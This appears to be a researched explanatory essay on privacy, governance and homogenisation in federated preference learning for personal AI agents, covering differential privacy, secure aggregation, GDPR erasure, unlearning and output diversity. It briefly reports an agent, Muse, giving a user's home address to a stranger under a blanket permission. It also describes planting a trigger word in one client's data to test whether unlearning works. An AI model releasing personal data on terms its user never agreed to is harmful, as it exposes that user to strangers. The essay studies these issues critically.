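In the earlier round, each agent contributed its weight times its number of pairs to the weighted average, which came to 24 for Ana, −6 for Tom and 0 for Priya. Suppose Ana and Tom share the number 100, Ana and Priya share 37, and Tom and Priya share 12.

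| Agent | True contribution | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 24 | +100 + 37 | 161 |
| Tom's | −6 | −100 + 12 | −94 |
| Priya's | 0 | −37 − 12 | −49 |

The three received numbers add up to 18. The agents can total their counts in the same way, which gives 100, so the server gets the correct average of 18/100 = 0.18. In practice the random numbers come from a huge range, so 161 reveals nothing about Ana. The method also has to handle agents that drop out halfway through.

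The server's operator can still see the sum. If it secretly runs Tom's and Priya's agents, it can subtract their contributions and recover Ana's 24. It can also estimate her number by comparing a round that includes her with one that doesn't, if the other contributions have changed little. Kale's minimum of 25 participants makes this harder, but it doesn't stop an operator that can create 24 fake agents.

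Experiments differ on how much an honestly computed sum of clients' updates reveals. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained the last layer of an image model on people's sketches. From one client's update, the server could identify exactly which kinds of sketch the client held, such as suns or clouds, though its reconstructions looked like typical examples rather than the client's own drawings. The server also estimated how many sketches of each kind there were. It got 87.5% right from one client's update but 75% from the sum of five or ten clients' updates, less than the 80% it would have got by assuming equal numbers of each kind.

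Text may be easier to recover from combined updates. *SOMP* (2026) describes an attack that separates texts mixed in one update. The attack improved most on earlier ones when the texts were long or there were many of them. Secure aggregation therefore protects best when many real people take part. It also makes a malicious participant harder to spot, because it hides individual updates.

### Limiting what one person can change

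Differential privacy applies to whatever the network releases, including the sum and the finished model. Let D be everyone's data and D′ the same data without one person. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller one gives more protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures, such as one in 100,000.

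Suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana took part in the network for people with depression. Leaving δ aside, a model released with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%. These limits are the most the guarantee allows, and a real attack may not reach them.

Some methods protect only a single preference pair, not everything a person contributes. If each of Ana's 60 pairs has ε = 0.1, all 60 together have ε = 6, which is a far weaker guarantee for Ana. Personal agents need protection for whole users, so that removing everything Ana contributed would make little difference to the result.

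The standard method first shortens every update longer than a fixed length C to that length (clipping). It then averages the n updates, counting each user equally, and adds random noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of sC/n, where s is the noise setting. No single person can move the average by more than C/n, so the standard deviation of the noise is s times the largest effect one person can have.

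Counts work in the same way. In the last section's example, the summary showed that nineteen of twenty users on a route chose economy. It included no names, but someone who knows how nineteen of them travelled can work out how the twentieth did. With s = 10, the noise on the count has a standard deviation of 10, which makes "nineteen of twenty" useless but leaves "19,000 of 20,000" almost unchanged.

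### Why five people disappear in the noise

The noise that protects one person also hides small groups. If k users want the same unusual thing, together they can shift the average by at most kC/n. Dividing by the noise gives

(kC/n) / (sC/n) = k/s

The size of the network cancels out, so with s = 10, five users who all agree produce a signal half as large as the noise whether the network has a thousand members or a billion. If all five preferred step-free station entrances, the server couldn't distinguish their preference from chance in any one round.

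A larger network helps a group that grows with it. If 0.5% of users need step-free entrances, that is five people in a network of a thousand but 5,000 in a network of a million, where their signal is 500 times the noise. People whose needs are rare in absolute numbers lose out.

Over R rounds, the group's combined push grows by a factor of R. The independent noise partly cancels, so it grows only by a factor of √R, and the ratio of signal to noise becomes √R × k/s. But each round uses up some of the privacy budget. The table assumes s = 10, a group of five, everyone taking part in every round, and δ = 1 in 100,000.

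| Rounds | Group's signal compared with the noise | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 400 | 10 | 10 |

After 100 rounds, the group's signal is clear, at five times the noise. Each member's signal is always a fifth of the group's, whatever the noise level s or the number of rounds R, so it has also grown, from 0.1 times the noise after one round to 1 times the noise. If the operator wants to limit the total privacy loss over 100 rounds to that of a single round, it has to raise s from 10 to 100, and the group's signal falls back to 0.5 times the noise.

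In most systems the server picks a random sample of agents each round. This uses up the budget more slowly, but the five users are rarely all in the sample, so their signal is weaker.

Noise is a further problem for large models because it is added to every weight. In a model with a million weights, the total noise is about 1,000 times (the square root of a million) as long as the noise in any one direction. With s = 10, its length is about 10,000C/n, so in a network of 10,000 people the noise would be as long as the largest possible average update. For the earlier adapter with 12,288 weights, the two would be equal with about 1,100 people. This is a good reason to train small adapters in a private network, although their size alone doesn't protect privacy.

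### How much accuracy goes

Large networks can train accurate models under differential privacy. In 2018, McMahan and other researchers at Google trained a word-prediction model on Reddit posts from about 763,000 users, protecting all of each user's posts at ε = 4.6 and δ of one in a billion. The model was almost as accurate as one trained without noise. The main drawback was that training took more computing power, because each round needed many more users to average out the noise.

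Google has since used the approach in Gboard, its phone keyboard. In 2022 it announced that the keyboard's Spanish next-word model had a formal privacy guarantee of 0.81 on a different scale, called zero-concentrated differential privacy. The settings in the table above would reach that level after about 160 rounds, when the combined signal from a group of five would be roughly six times the noise.

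These results may be too encouraging for preference data. Spanish speakers mostly agree about which word comes next, whereas personal agents are useful partly because their users disagree. Average accuracy can also hide losses for small groups. If a network wrongly predicts what five of its 10,000 users want, its average accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. An operator would need to measure accuracy for small groups separately, and the noise makes it difficult to find out who is in them.

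The five users can still train their own adapters, which need no noise as long as they stay on the users' devices. But the users no longer learn from one another, so a sixth person with the same need would start from nothing.

The amount of noise in the average also depends on who adds it. If the server does, people must trust it with their exact updates. If every agent adds enough noise to protect itself without help, the noise in the average is sC/√n instead of the sC/n from a trusted server, which is 100 times as much with 10,000 users. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so each agent can add just a small share of the noise, and the shares add up to the same total that a trusted server would have added. This works if enough agents add their share.

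### Hiding data from the machine's owner

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data secret from the company operating the hardware. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Before sending anything there, Ana's phone requests a signed fingerprint of the software inside from the chip and checks that the fingerprint matches a version she has reason to trust. Anthropic, which is researching the technique for its own models, describes the aim as keeping data encrypted except while it is being processed.

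Meta already uses it in WhatsApp. Messages there are encrypted so that Meta can't read them, but a phone is too weak to run a large model that summarises them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes sending requests for summaries to a protected area in the cloud. The system runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. The security company Trail of Bits audited it and concluded in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the fingerprint must cover everything that could affect security. If it leaves out a settings file, for example, an insider might change that file and the fingerprint would still match.

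Some gaps are in the hardware. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a blog post about a chat service Meta built in a similar way, lists unencrypted memory in the graphics chips and unencrypted links between them. AMD also gives no assurance against certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Meta had not yet given outside researchers all the access it had promised. The post still approves of the design, because an attacker would need sophisticated methods, while one employee or a court order is enough to open an ordinary database.

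Muse Confidential VM, the encrypted version of Muse that Meta has announced, would extend this kind of protection to a whole personal agent. Meta appears not to have released it by early December 2026. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), some of the user's data leave the machine in the current version to run the language model and to report on how the system is working. Encrypting the machine alone would not protect the text sent to the model, so Meta would also have to protect that step.

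A federated network could run its server on such hardware. If users could check the software, the operator would be unable to look at single updates or leave out the noise. But the hardware protects data only while a computer is processing them. It doesn't limit what the finished model reveals, or prevent an agent from sending an address to a stranger, as Robb's Muse did.

### Sending the right thing to the right person

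Robb was not trying to keep his address secret, because a buyer has to know where to collect a keyboard. An address blurred by noise would have been no use. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed a theory called contextual integrity that explains cases like this better than secrecy does. It holds that information is private when it flows in the way its setting allows.

Each flow has five parts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Ana's doctor may share what she says about her insulin with a specialist who treats her, but not with her employer. In Robb's case, the information and the recipient were plausible for a sale, but the terms were wrong. A seller normally gives out an address after accepting an offer and agreeing on a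 time. The "always allow" permission let Muse use the address but included neither condition.

Differential privacy limits how much the network's output depends on one person's contribution. It doesn't restrict who receives information or on what terms, so a network can meet the limit and still send information where it shouldn't go. Suppose the collective model learns from thousands of users that a taste for low-sugar recipes and fixed mealtimes usually means diabetes. No single user made much difference to this, so the guarantee holds. But an insurer that gets hold of Tom's recipe choices can use the model to guess that he has diabetes, even if he never joined the network. Whether that is acceptable depends on what insurers are allowed to know, not on the value of ε.

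The guarantee protects the people who contribute data, who may not be the people the data are about. Suppose Tom messages twenty friends that he is getting divorced, and all their agents train on his message. The method treats this as contributions from twenty people. With s = 10, twenty matching contributions can together reach twice the noise level in a single round, so the method may protect each friend's part in the conversation and still expose Tom's divorce.

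Contextual integrity is harder to turn into software than a noise setting because its norms are mostly unwritten, differ between families and countries, and are disputed. MIXUA's four audiences are a rough attempt that covers who may receive a note but not on what terms. But some terms are simple enough to write down. A network could share the procedure "confirm the buyer and the time with your user before giving out an address". This procedure contains nobody's address, and it would have kept the stranger away from Robb's door.

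## Who controls the collective model, and what can a person take back?

Robb could revoke the permission that let Muse give out his address. People who share preferences with a network have less control, because somebody else decides what their contributions do to the collective model and how long they stay in it. That means settling at least five questions:

- Who may join?
- How much does each person's contribution count?
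- What may people use the model for?
- How often does it change?
- Who can inspect it?

The answer to the second question changes the model, even though it can look like a technical setting. Counting people by their number of pairs moved the earlier three-agent model to 0.18, while counting them equally would have moved it to 0.07.

Kale's draft gives a "policy authority" several of these decisions, including who may take part and when the operator may release a model, but does not specify who that authority should be. The table shows who would typically decide under four kinds of control.

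| Decision | Company | Cooperative or data trust | Public body | Open protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | The company, through its terms | Members or trustees | The agency, under its founding law | Anyone with compatible software |
| Weight of each person | The company | Members or trustees | The agency | Whoever runs the aggregation |
| Permitted uses | The company | Members or trustees, often project by project | The founding law | Each user, for their own data |
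| Frequency of updates | The company | Elected board or trustees | The agency | Each agent can accept or refuse a new version |
| Inspection | The company and regulators | Members and their auditors | Courts, legislators and often the public | Anyone, for the code |

None of the four yet runs a preference-sharing network of personal agents, but each has a related example. Google's Gboard keyboard is an example of company control. Google chooses the model and the release date, and users decide only whether to take part. MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative founded in 2015, let account holders choose which research projects could use their data, and those who became members could vote on how the cooperative was run. In a data trust, trustees manage data for a group of people and owe them a legal duty of loyalty. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people should be able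 to choose among competing trusts, but few exist.

In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public-sector language model. They published its weights and training code, and excluded from its training data websites that had objected to AI crawlers, including those that objected only after being crawled. Apertus is unusually open to inspection, but it doesn't learn from people's personal agents.

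*Toward Trustworthy Personal AI* (Spadea, Carta and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-protocol design that combines federated learning with Solid, a system of personal data stores that apps must ask permission to read. Ana's store would hold a consent record naming the agent, the data it may use and the purpose. If she withdrew consent, the store would refuse access immediately, but weights that a server had already averaged would not change. She could also see which training rounds had used her data. The design isn't in use, and Spadea and colleagues tested the learning part before connecting it fully to Solid.

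### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. These rights apply to a collective model only if its weights contain personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, set out a test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data of anyone in the training set from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They decide case by case, based on evidence from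 the operator.

A model designed to give out personal data from its training can't be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. By analogy, an adapter trained to reproduce Tom's tastes is very likely personal data about Tom if anyone can link it to him. A collective model trained on a million people with strong differential privacy is much more likely to count as anonymous.

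In *Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, applied similar reasoning to agents' updates. It says operators should check at the design stage whether anyone could extract personal information from the updates. The EDPS thinks that reconstructing the original data may be impossible in most cases, but it warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. The attack in *TIGER*, which recovered much of the wording of short texts from noisy updates, suggests that the EDPS's view of reconstruction is optimistic for language models. Keeping data on people's devices doesn't exempt the operator from the law, though the EDPS expects it to make consent easier to manage.

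Before deploying a model that contains personal data, a company should check whether the company that trained it did so lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. An anonymous model also contains no personal data for Ana to have erased. Her preference for short answers could shape Tom's agent for years without infringing her rights, because the GDPR protects information about her but gives her no claim over her influence on the model.

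### Who has to answer a request

Under Article 26 of the GDPR, parties that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. They must agree who handles which duties, and a person can bring a request to any of them. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly. In 2018 it held that an organisation with a Facebook page shared responsibility for the data Facebook collected from visitors, although it received only anonymous statistics. In 2019 it held that a website with an embedded "Like" button was responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

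On this reasoning, a company that enrols its employees' agents in a network would probably be a joint controller for the training it helps set up, even if it never sees an update. Ana probably wouldn't be, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. The exemption doesn't cover an operator that provides the means for those activities. Direct exchange between agents is harder to classify, since there may be no operator. The Court ruled in 2003 that publishing information online for an unlimited audience isn't a household activity, so users might bear some responsibility.

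Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure in several situations, such as when they withdraw consent and the operator has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The operator normally has a month to respond. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful. If the weights still contain Ana's data, erasure should in principle cover them too, but the GDPR has no specific rule on how to erase a person's data from weights.

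### What the EU's reform had changed by December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal's original text, information that could identify someone would not always have counted as personal data. A network operator could then have argued that updates it could not trace to anyone fell outside the GDPR.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its own position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), it keeps the existing definition. The Council does want to change the rules on AI training. Operators can already train without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", but they must show that the training is necessary, that no less intrusive method would do and that people's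 rights don't outweigh the interest. Federated learning arguably makes it harder to claim that central collection is necessary.

The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would presume such an interest whenever a company processes data "in the context of AI", leaving people to object afterwards. noyb is a party to the dispute, and White describes the change more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground while keeping appropriate safeguards. If noyb is right, many people would have to find out that a network was using their data before they could stop it.

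None of this was law in early December 2026. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the European Parliament. On 19 November, a coalition was still appealing to legislators to protect citizens' rights, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) in December that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of divisions in its largest group. The institutions can't begin joint talks until Parliament has a position. In June, Parliament approved simplifications to a different law, the AI Act, as it announced in *AI Act* (2026).

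### State laws in the United States

About twenty US states have general privacy laws, most of which let residents see, correct, delete and move data that larger companies hold about them. Small differences in wording matter for shared memories. California's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the person, while Virginia's also covers information obtained about the person from others. If Tom's agent tells the operator that Ana is ill, Ana has a clearer right to delete that information under Virginia's law. California has gone further on models, and since 2025 its definition of personal information has expressly covered AI systems that can output it.

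Regulators can also order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

### Taking one person out of the average

A note in a shared memory is easy to delete if it came from one person. But in ShareMem, a language model may have merged Ana's lesson with Tom's. To remove Ana's part, the operator would have to rewrite the note from Tom's session alone. That requires a record of who contributed what, which Rezazadeh and colleagues' system keeps. Agents that have copied the note must delete their copies as well.

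Averaged weights contain no separate entry for Ana. Suppose the three agents in the earlier example train for two rounds and Ana then withdraws. If the server recalculated both averages using only the updates Tom and Priya originally sent, the result would be wrong. In the second round, they were training a model that Ana's updates had already pulled towards short answers, so their updates partly corrected for hers. Without her updates, those corrections push the model too far towards long answers.

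| Method | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, with Ana | 0.180 | 0.315 |
| Drop Ana's updates, keep the others | −0.150 | −0.345 |
| FedEraser | −0.150 | −0.322 |
| Retrain without Ana | −0.150 | −0.263 |

According to Kale, the only way to remove Ana's influence completely is to retrain the model from a version that predates her first contribution. This takes more work the longer ago she joined, and it uses up more of the remaining users' privacy budgets. Those users must also be available and still have their old data.

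FedEraser, which Gaoyang Liu and colleagues published in 2021, reuses part of the original training to save time:

1. During training, the server stores every agent's update at regular intervals, such as every second round.
2. When Ana leaves, the server goes back to the starting model and recalculates the first stored round without her.
3. For each later stored round, the remaining agents train briefly on the repaired model. The server takes the direction of each fresh update and the length of the old one.
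4. It averages these updates, changes the model and moves on to the next stored round.

The rule for each agent is

repaired update = length of old update × (fresh update / length of fresh update)

In the example, where the server stored both rounds, Priya's old second update was −0.045, because Ana had pushed the model above Priya's 50% share of short choices. On the repaired model, which starts the round at −0.150, Priya's fresh update is +0.037. FedEraser combines the old update's size with the fresh update's sign, so it uses +0.045. Tom's update stays at −0.245, although a fresh one would be −0.163. The result is closer to retraining than simply dropping Ana's updates, but it still relies on the old update sizes. With one weight, an update's direction is only a plus or minus sign. In a model with millions of weights, the direction carries far more information, so this example probably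 understates how well the method works.

Liu and colleagues expect their method to take a quarter of the work of retraining, because it repeats half the rounds with half the local training in each.

Researchers test such a method by also retraining a model without the person's data and comparing the two. The repaired model should be about as accurate for everybody else, and a membership inference attack should be no better at identifying the departed person's data than it is against the retrained model. Researchers can also plant an unusual pattern in one client's data, such as a nonsense word that makes the model prefer any answer containing it, and check that the pattern stops working after removal. A failed attack doesn't prove removal, since a better attack might succeed.

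FedEraser also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server would need to store individual updates. Each agent could keep its own old updates and do the repair itself, but people replace their phones and lose data.

Leaving can also reveal a person's preferences. When Ana withdraws and the operator retrains, the weight falls from 0.315 to −0.263, so anyone who has both versions can tell that she liked short answers. Every agent has received the old version, and the operator can't be sure they all delete it. Handling many departures together would hide each person better, but people who leave would have to wait for their influence to be removed.

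Kale lists two options that leave the weights unchanged. The operator can rely on differential privacy to argue that nobody's influence is large enough to need removal, though the draft leaves lawyers to decide whether this satisfies a legal duty. Or it can state in its terms that leaving affects only future rounds, but in Europe such a term couldn't override a right to erasure. Whichever method an operator chooses, Kale recommends disclosing it to people before they join.

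### People who never agreed

A personal agent's memory holds a lot of information about people other than its user. Suppose Priya asks her agent to write a message to a friend who is having chemotherapy, and she prefers the second draft to the first. The preference pair recorded from her choice now contains the friend's diagnosis. The friend may not have an account with the network, and so may have no setting to switch off.

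Priya's own use is probably a household activity, but the operator's training isn't. An operator that gets personal data from someone else normally has to inform the person concerned within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Informing Priya's friend may well be impossible in a federated network, because the operator never sees the friend's name. For the same reason, the operator can't search everyone's agents for data to erase. It could ask every agent to forget the friend, but that would reveal to all of them that the friend had something to hide.

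Health data also need a stronger legal basis, such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the restrictions on sensitive data apply to the whole set. Preference pairs from everyday life would often be mixed in this way. The Council's position on the Omnibus would allow more use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards.

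The best protection is to keep such details out of the training data. Priya's agent could replace the diagnosis in both drafts with "an illness", or skip every pair that mentions another person. Kale recommends filtering on the participant's side rather than relying on the model in training to determine what is safe to share. Strict filtering would make the network less useful, since its agents would learn little about how people like to treat their friends.

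### When the operator wants something else

Suppose the operator secretly adds 0.2 to its reward model's score for bookings with a train company that pays it. If a user likes two companies equally, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the paying company a 55% chance of being chosen instead of 50%. Over a million such bookings, that company would gain about 50,000 sales, and no user could tell from their own trips. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has a reason to influence what Muse recommends, though that isn't evidence that it does.

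A legal duty of loyalty would prohibit the hidden bonus. Jack Balkin, a legal scholar, has argued that companies holding people's data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company whose profits depend on advertising can't be loyal to its users while its directors also have duties to shareholders. Loyalty is also hard to define for a collective model. A lawyer whose clients have opposing interests usually has to drop at least one of them, but a network has to balance Ana's wishes against Tom's in every round.

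Portable preference records would make it easier to leave a network. The GDPR already lets people take the data they provided to a service, if the processing rests on consent or a contract. Regulators interpret this to include records of what people did but not what the company inferred from those records, so Ana could probably take her choices between answers but not the operator's profile of her. Her choices may be enough, since 160 or fewer were often enough to adapt a common model in Kim and colleagues' simulations. However, moving the record doesn't remove her influence from the old model, and the threat of leaving puts little pressure on the operator if every other network has a similar bonus.

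Audits are better at finding the bonus. An auditor with access to the reward model could swap the names of the two train companies and see the score change by 0.2. An outsider who sees only the bookings would need about 800 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 55% and 50%. Kale's draft includes an audit log of settings and release decisions, which would help if the operator doesn't also control the log. An audit can check whether a model follows its stated policy, but users may still disagree with the policy.

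### What authority did OpenAI's survey have?

Developers can ask the public about the policy itself. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking, but didn't review the Model Spec directly. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on this one model's interpretation of the Spec, and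 its earlier training on data about human preferences may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

Researchers and language models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality, so the participants' answers were advisory. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and OpenAI acknowledges that a largely automated process may lack legitimacy. OpenAI had some reason to keep the final decision, since participants judged individual responses without considering risks such as mass manipulation. It also published the survey data, so outsiders can compare the answers with the changes it made. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as a mechanism for public feedback.

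Formal voting rights can also be weak. From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on some policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012, about 88% of voters opposed a package of changes that included abolishing these votes, but only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users had voted, and Facebook adopted the changes. A network of personal agents could avoid the turnout problem by selecting a few hundred users at random and letting them decide a specific question, such as how much each person's contributions should count. The operator would have to promise in advance to accept their decision.

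## Does sharing make everyone's agent alike?

Even if users had a fair say in how a network weighs their contributions, their agents could still give everyone much the same answers. Suppose Ana, Tom and Priya each ask their agent for a wedding toast, and all three toasts compare marriage to a journey. The agents may run on one model that often produces the same ideas, or on different companies' models that produce similar ones. Or the three people may have come to like the same toasts after years of reading what agents write. The cause matters because switching to another company's agent would help only if the models differ, and personalisation can't restore variety that people no longer want.

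Researchers test whether a model repeats itself by asking it the same question many times and comparing every pair of answers, and whether models resemble each other by comparing answers across models. The usual measure is cosine similarity. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. To study people, researchers compare the work of those who had AI help with the work of those who didn't, or check whether people who disagreed at the start end up closer together.

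### How alike are the models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, a dataset they called Infinity-Chat. They put 100 of the questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. For 79% of the combinations of model and question in their main results, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In the study's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, which seemed to form two groups: time as a river and time as a weaver.

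That example did not hold up when Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined the content of the metaphors in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label each comparison. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. One image was thus dominant, and many others appeared less often. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

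They also objected to the baseline. Two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format, so they will always look more alike than answers to unrelated questions. A better comparison is between answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Such pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on the method for telling ideas apart. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Models do repeat themselves, but the original baseline exaggerated the effect.

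Jiang, Chai and colleagues had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety just by rewording the request, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% with the strongest wordings. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the labelling model could classify fewer answers.

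Neither study measured how much people's own answers vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be just as repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares human answers with those of 23 models with downloadable weights, using 390 questions in 13 languages. The questions and human answers come from an older public collection of conversations, in which about three volunteers answered each question.

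| Two answers to the same question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The gap between one model and several people appeared in all 13 languages. It also appeared with two other embedding models and with a simple count of shared four-character sequences. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, but when Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters for two of the measures, the results changed little. The evidence on different models is weaker because it comes from only one embedding model. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Models also tended to give less varied answers in the languages they translated into best, so the effect may grow as models improve.

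The finding that one model varies less than a group of people is therefore well supported. Different models probably also resemble each other more than people do, though the difference is smaller. But all three studies questioned the models without giving them any record of a user, so their results describe a personal agent before it has learned anything about Tom.

### How 60/40 becomes 100/0

A network can narrow this starting point further. Common tastes can outweigh rare ones when preferences are averaged, as in the earlier examples, but variety can also disappear when the reward model has recorded everyone's preferences correctly.

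Suppose that 60% of users prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and no agent adapts to its user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that correctly predicts this split scores a short answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than a long one. An agent that writes one draft of each kind and keeps the higher-scoring one will always send the short answer, so 40% of users never get the answer they prefer.

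Training a language model on the scores has nearly the same effect. Developers usually include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its strength is the constant β from direct preference optimisation. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved what the best possible model under this penalty would do. If a share p of people prefer the short answer, then

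odds of a short answer = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With p = 0.6, the fraction in brackets is 1.5. The table assumes that the starting model writes short and long answers equally often.

| β | Odds of a short answer | Short answers in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 1.5¹⁰⁰ | practically 100% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model, at 0.01 to 0.1. A theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that with no penalty, the best model always gives the top-scoring answer. A strong penalty has the opposite drawback, because it preserves the starting model's habits. If that model wrote short answers only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise their share to just 1.5%, even though most users want them. *On the Algorithmic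 Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this problem "preference collapse". Real training stops before it reaches the theoretical optimum, so the actual shift may be smaller.

A network that keeps retraining could reach the same result in small steps. If each new version uses the previous one as its starting model, the odds of a short answer multiply by 1.5 each time, even with β = 1. The share of short answers would be 60% after one version, 69% after two, 77% after three and 98% after ten.

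By then, the agents would also have narrowed the choices they learn from. If 98% of drafts are short, two independent drafts differ in length only about 4 times in 100, down from 50 at the start. Tom would usually be choosing between two short answers, and his agent would record which one he minded less. His taste for long answers would still appear in the few mixed pairs, but the network would have much less evidence of it.

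*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 15,000 people in five countries chose between chatbot answers that expressed different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a question, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. People who wanted such an answer usually could not choose one, and standard training methods could not learn the preference from sets like these.

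Reward models are also least reliable on questions of taste. Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less closely when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. A reward model may therefore score one of two equally popular answers higher, and training then favours that answer.

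### Do people become more alike?

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (November 2026), Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues compared several ways of working with an agent to invent scientific hypotheses and to write stories of three to five sentences. For each task and way of working, they collected 50 pieces and measured how much the pieces differed on average.

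Nguyen and colleagues simulated people copying the agent by using its answers unchanged, and variety fell most in this case. When asked why the stars might be vanishing one by one, people suggested aliens, a passing cloud and an artist erasing an illusion, while the agent repeatedly suggested dark matter. Variety fell less when people edited the agent's draft or the agent finished theirs. When the agent supplied only ideas and people wrote the text, hypotheses were more varied than when people worked alone, but stories were slightly less varied.

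The number of people using the agent matters too. Suppose that, without the agent, 90% of people compare time to a river and 10% compare it to a thief. Two people picked at random would then make different comparisons 18% of the time. If half of them switch to an agent that always compares time to a weaver, that figure rises to about 54%. If everyone switches, it falls to zero. Nguyen and colleagues found several cases where variety peaked at intermediate levels of use, though they calculated these levels by mixing texts written with and without the agent, not by observing who chose to use it.

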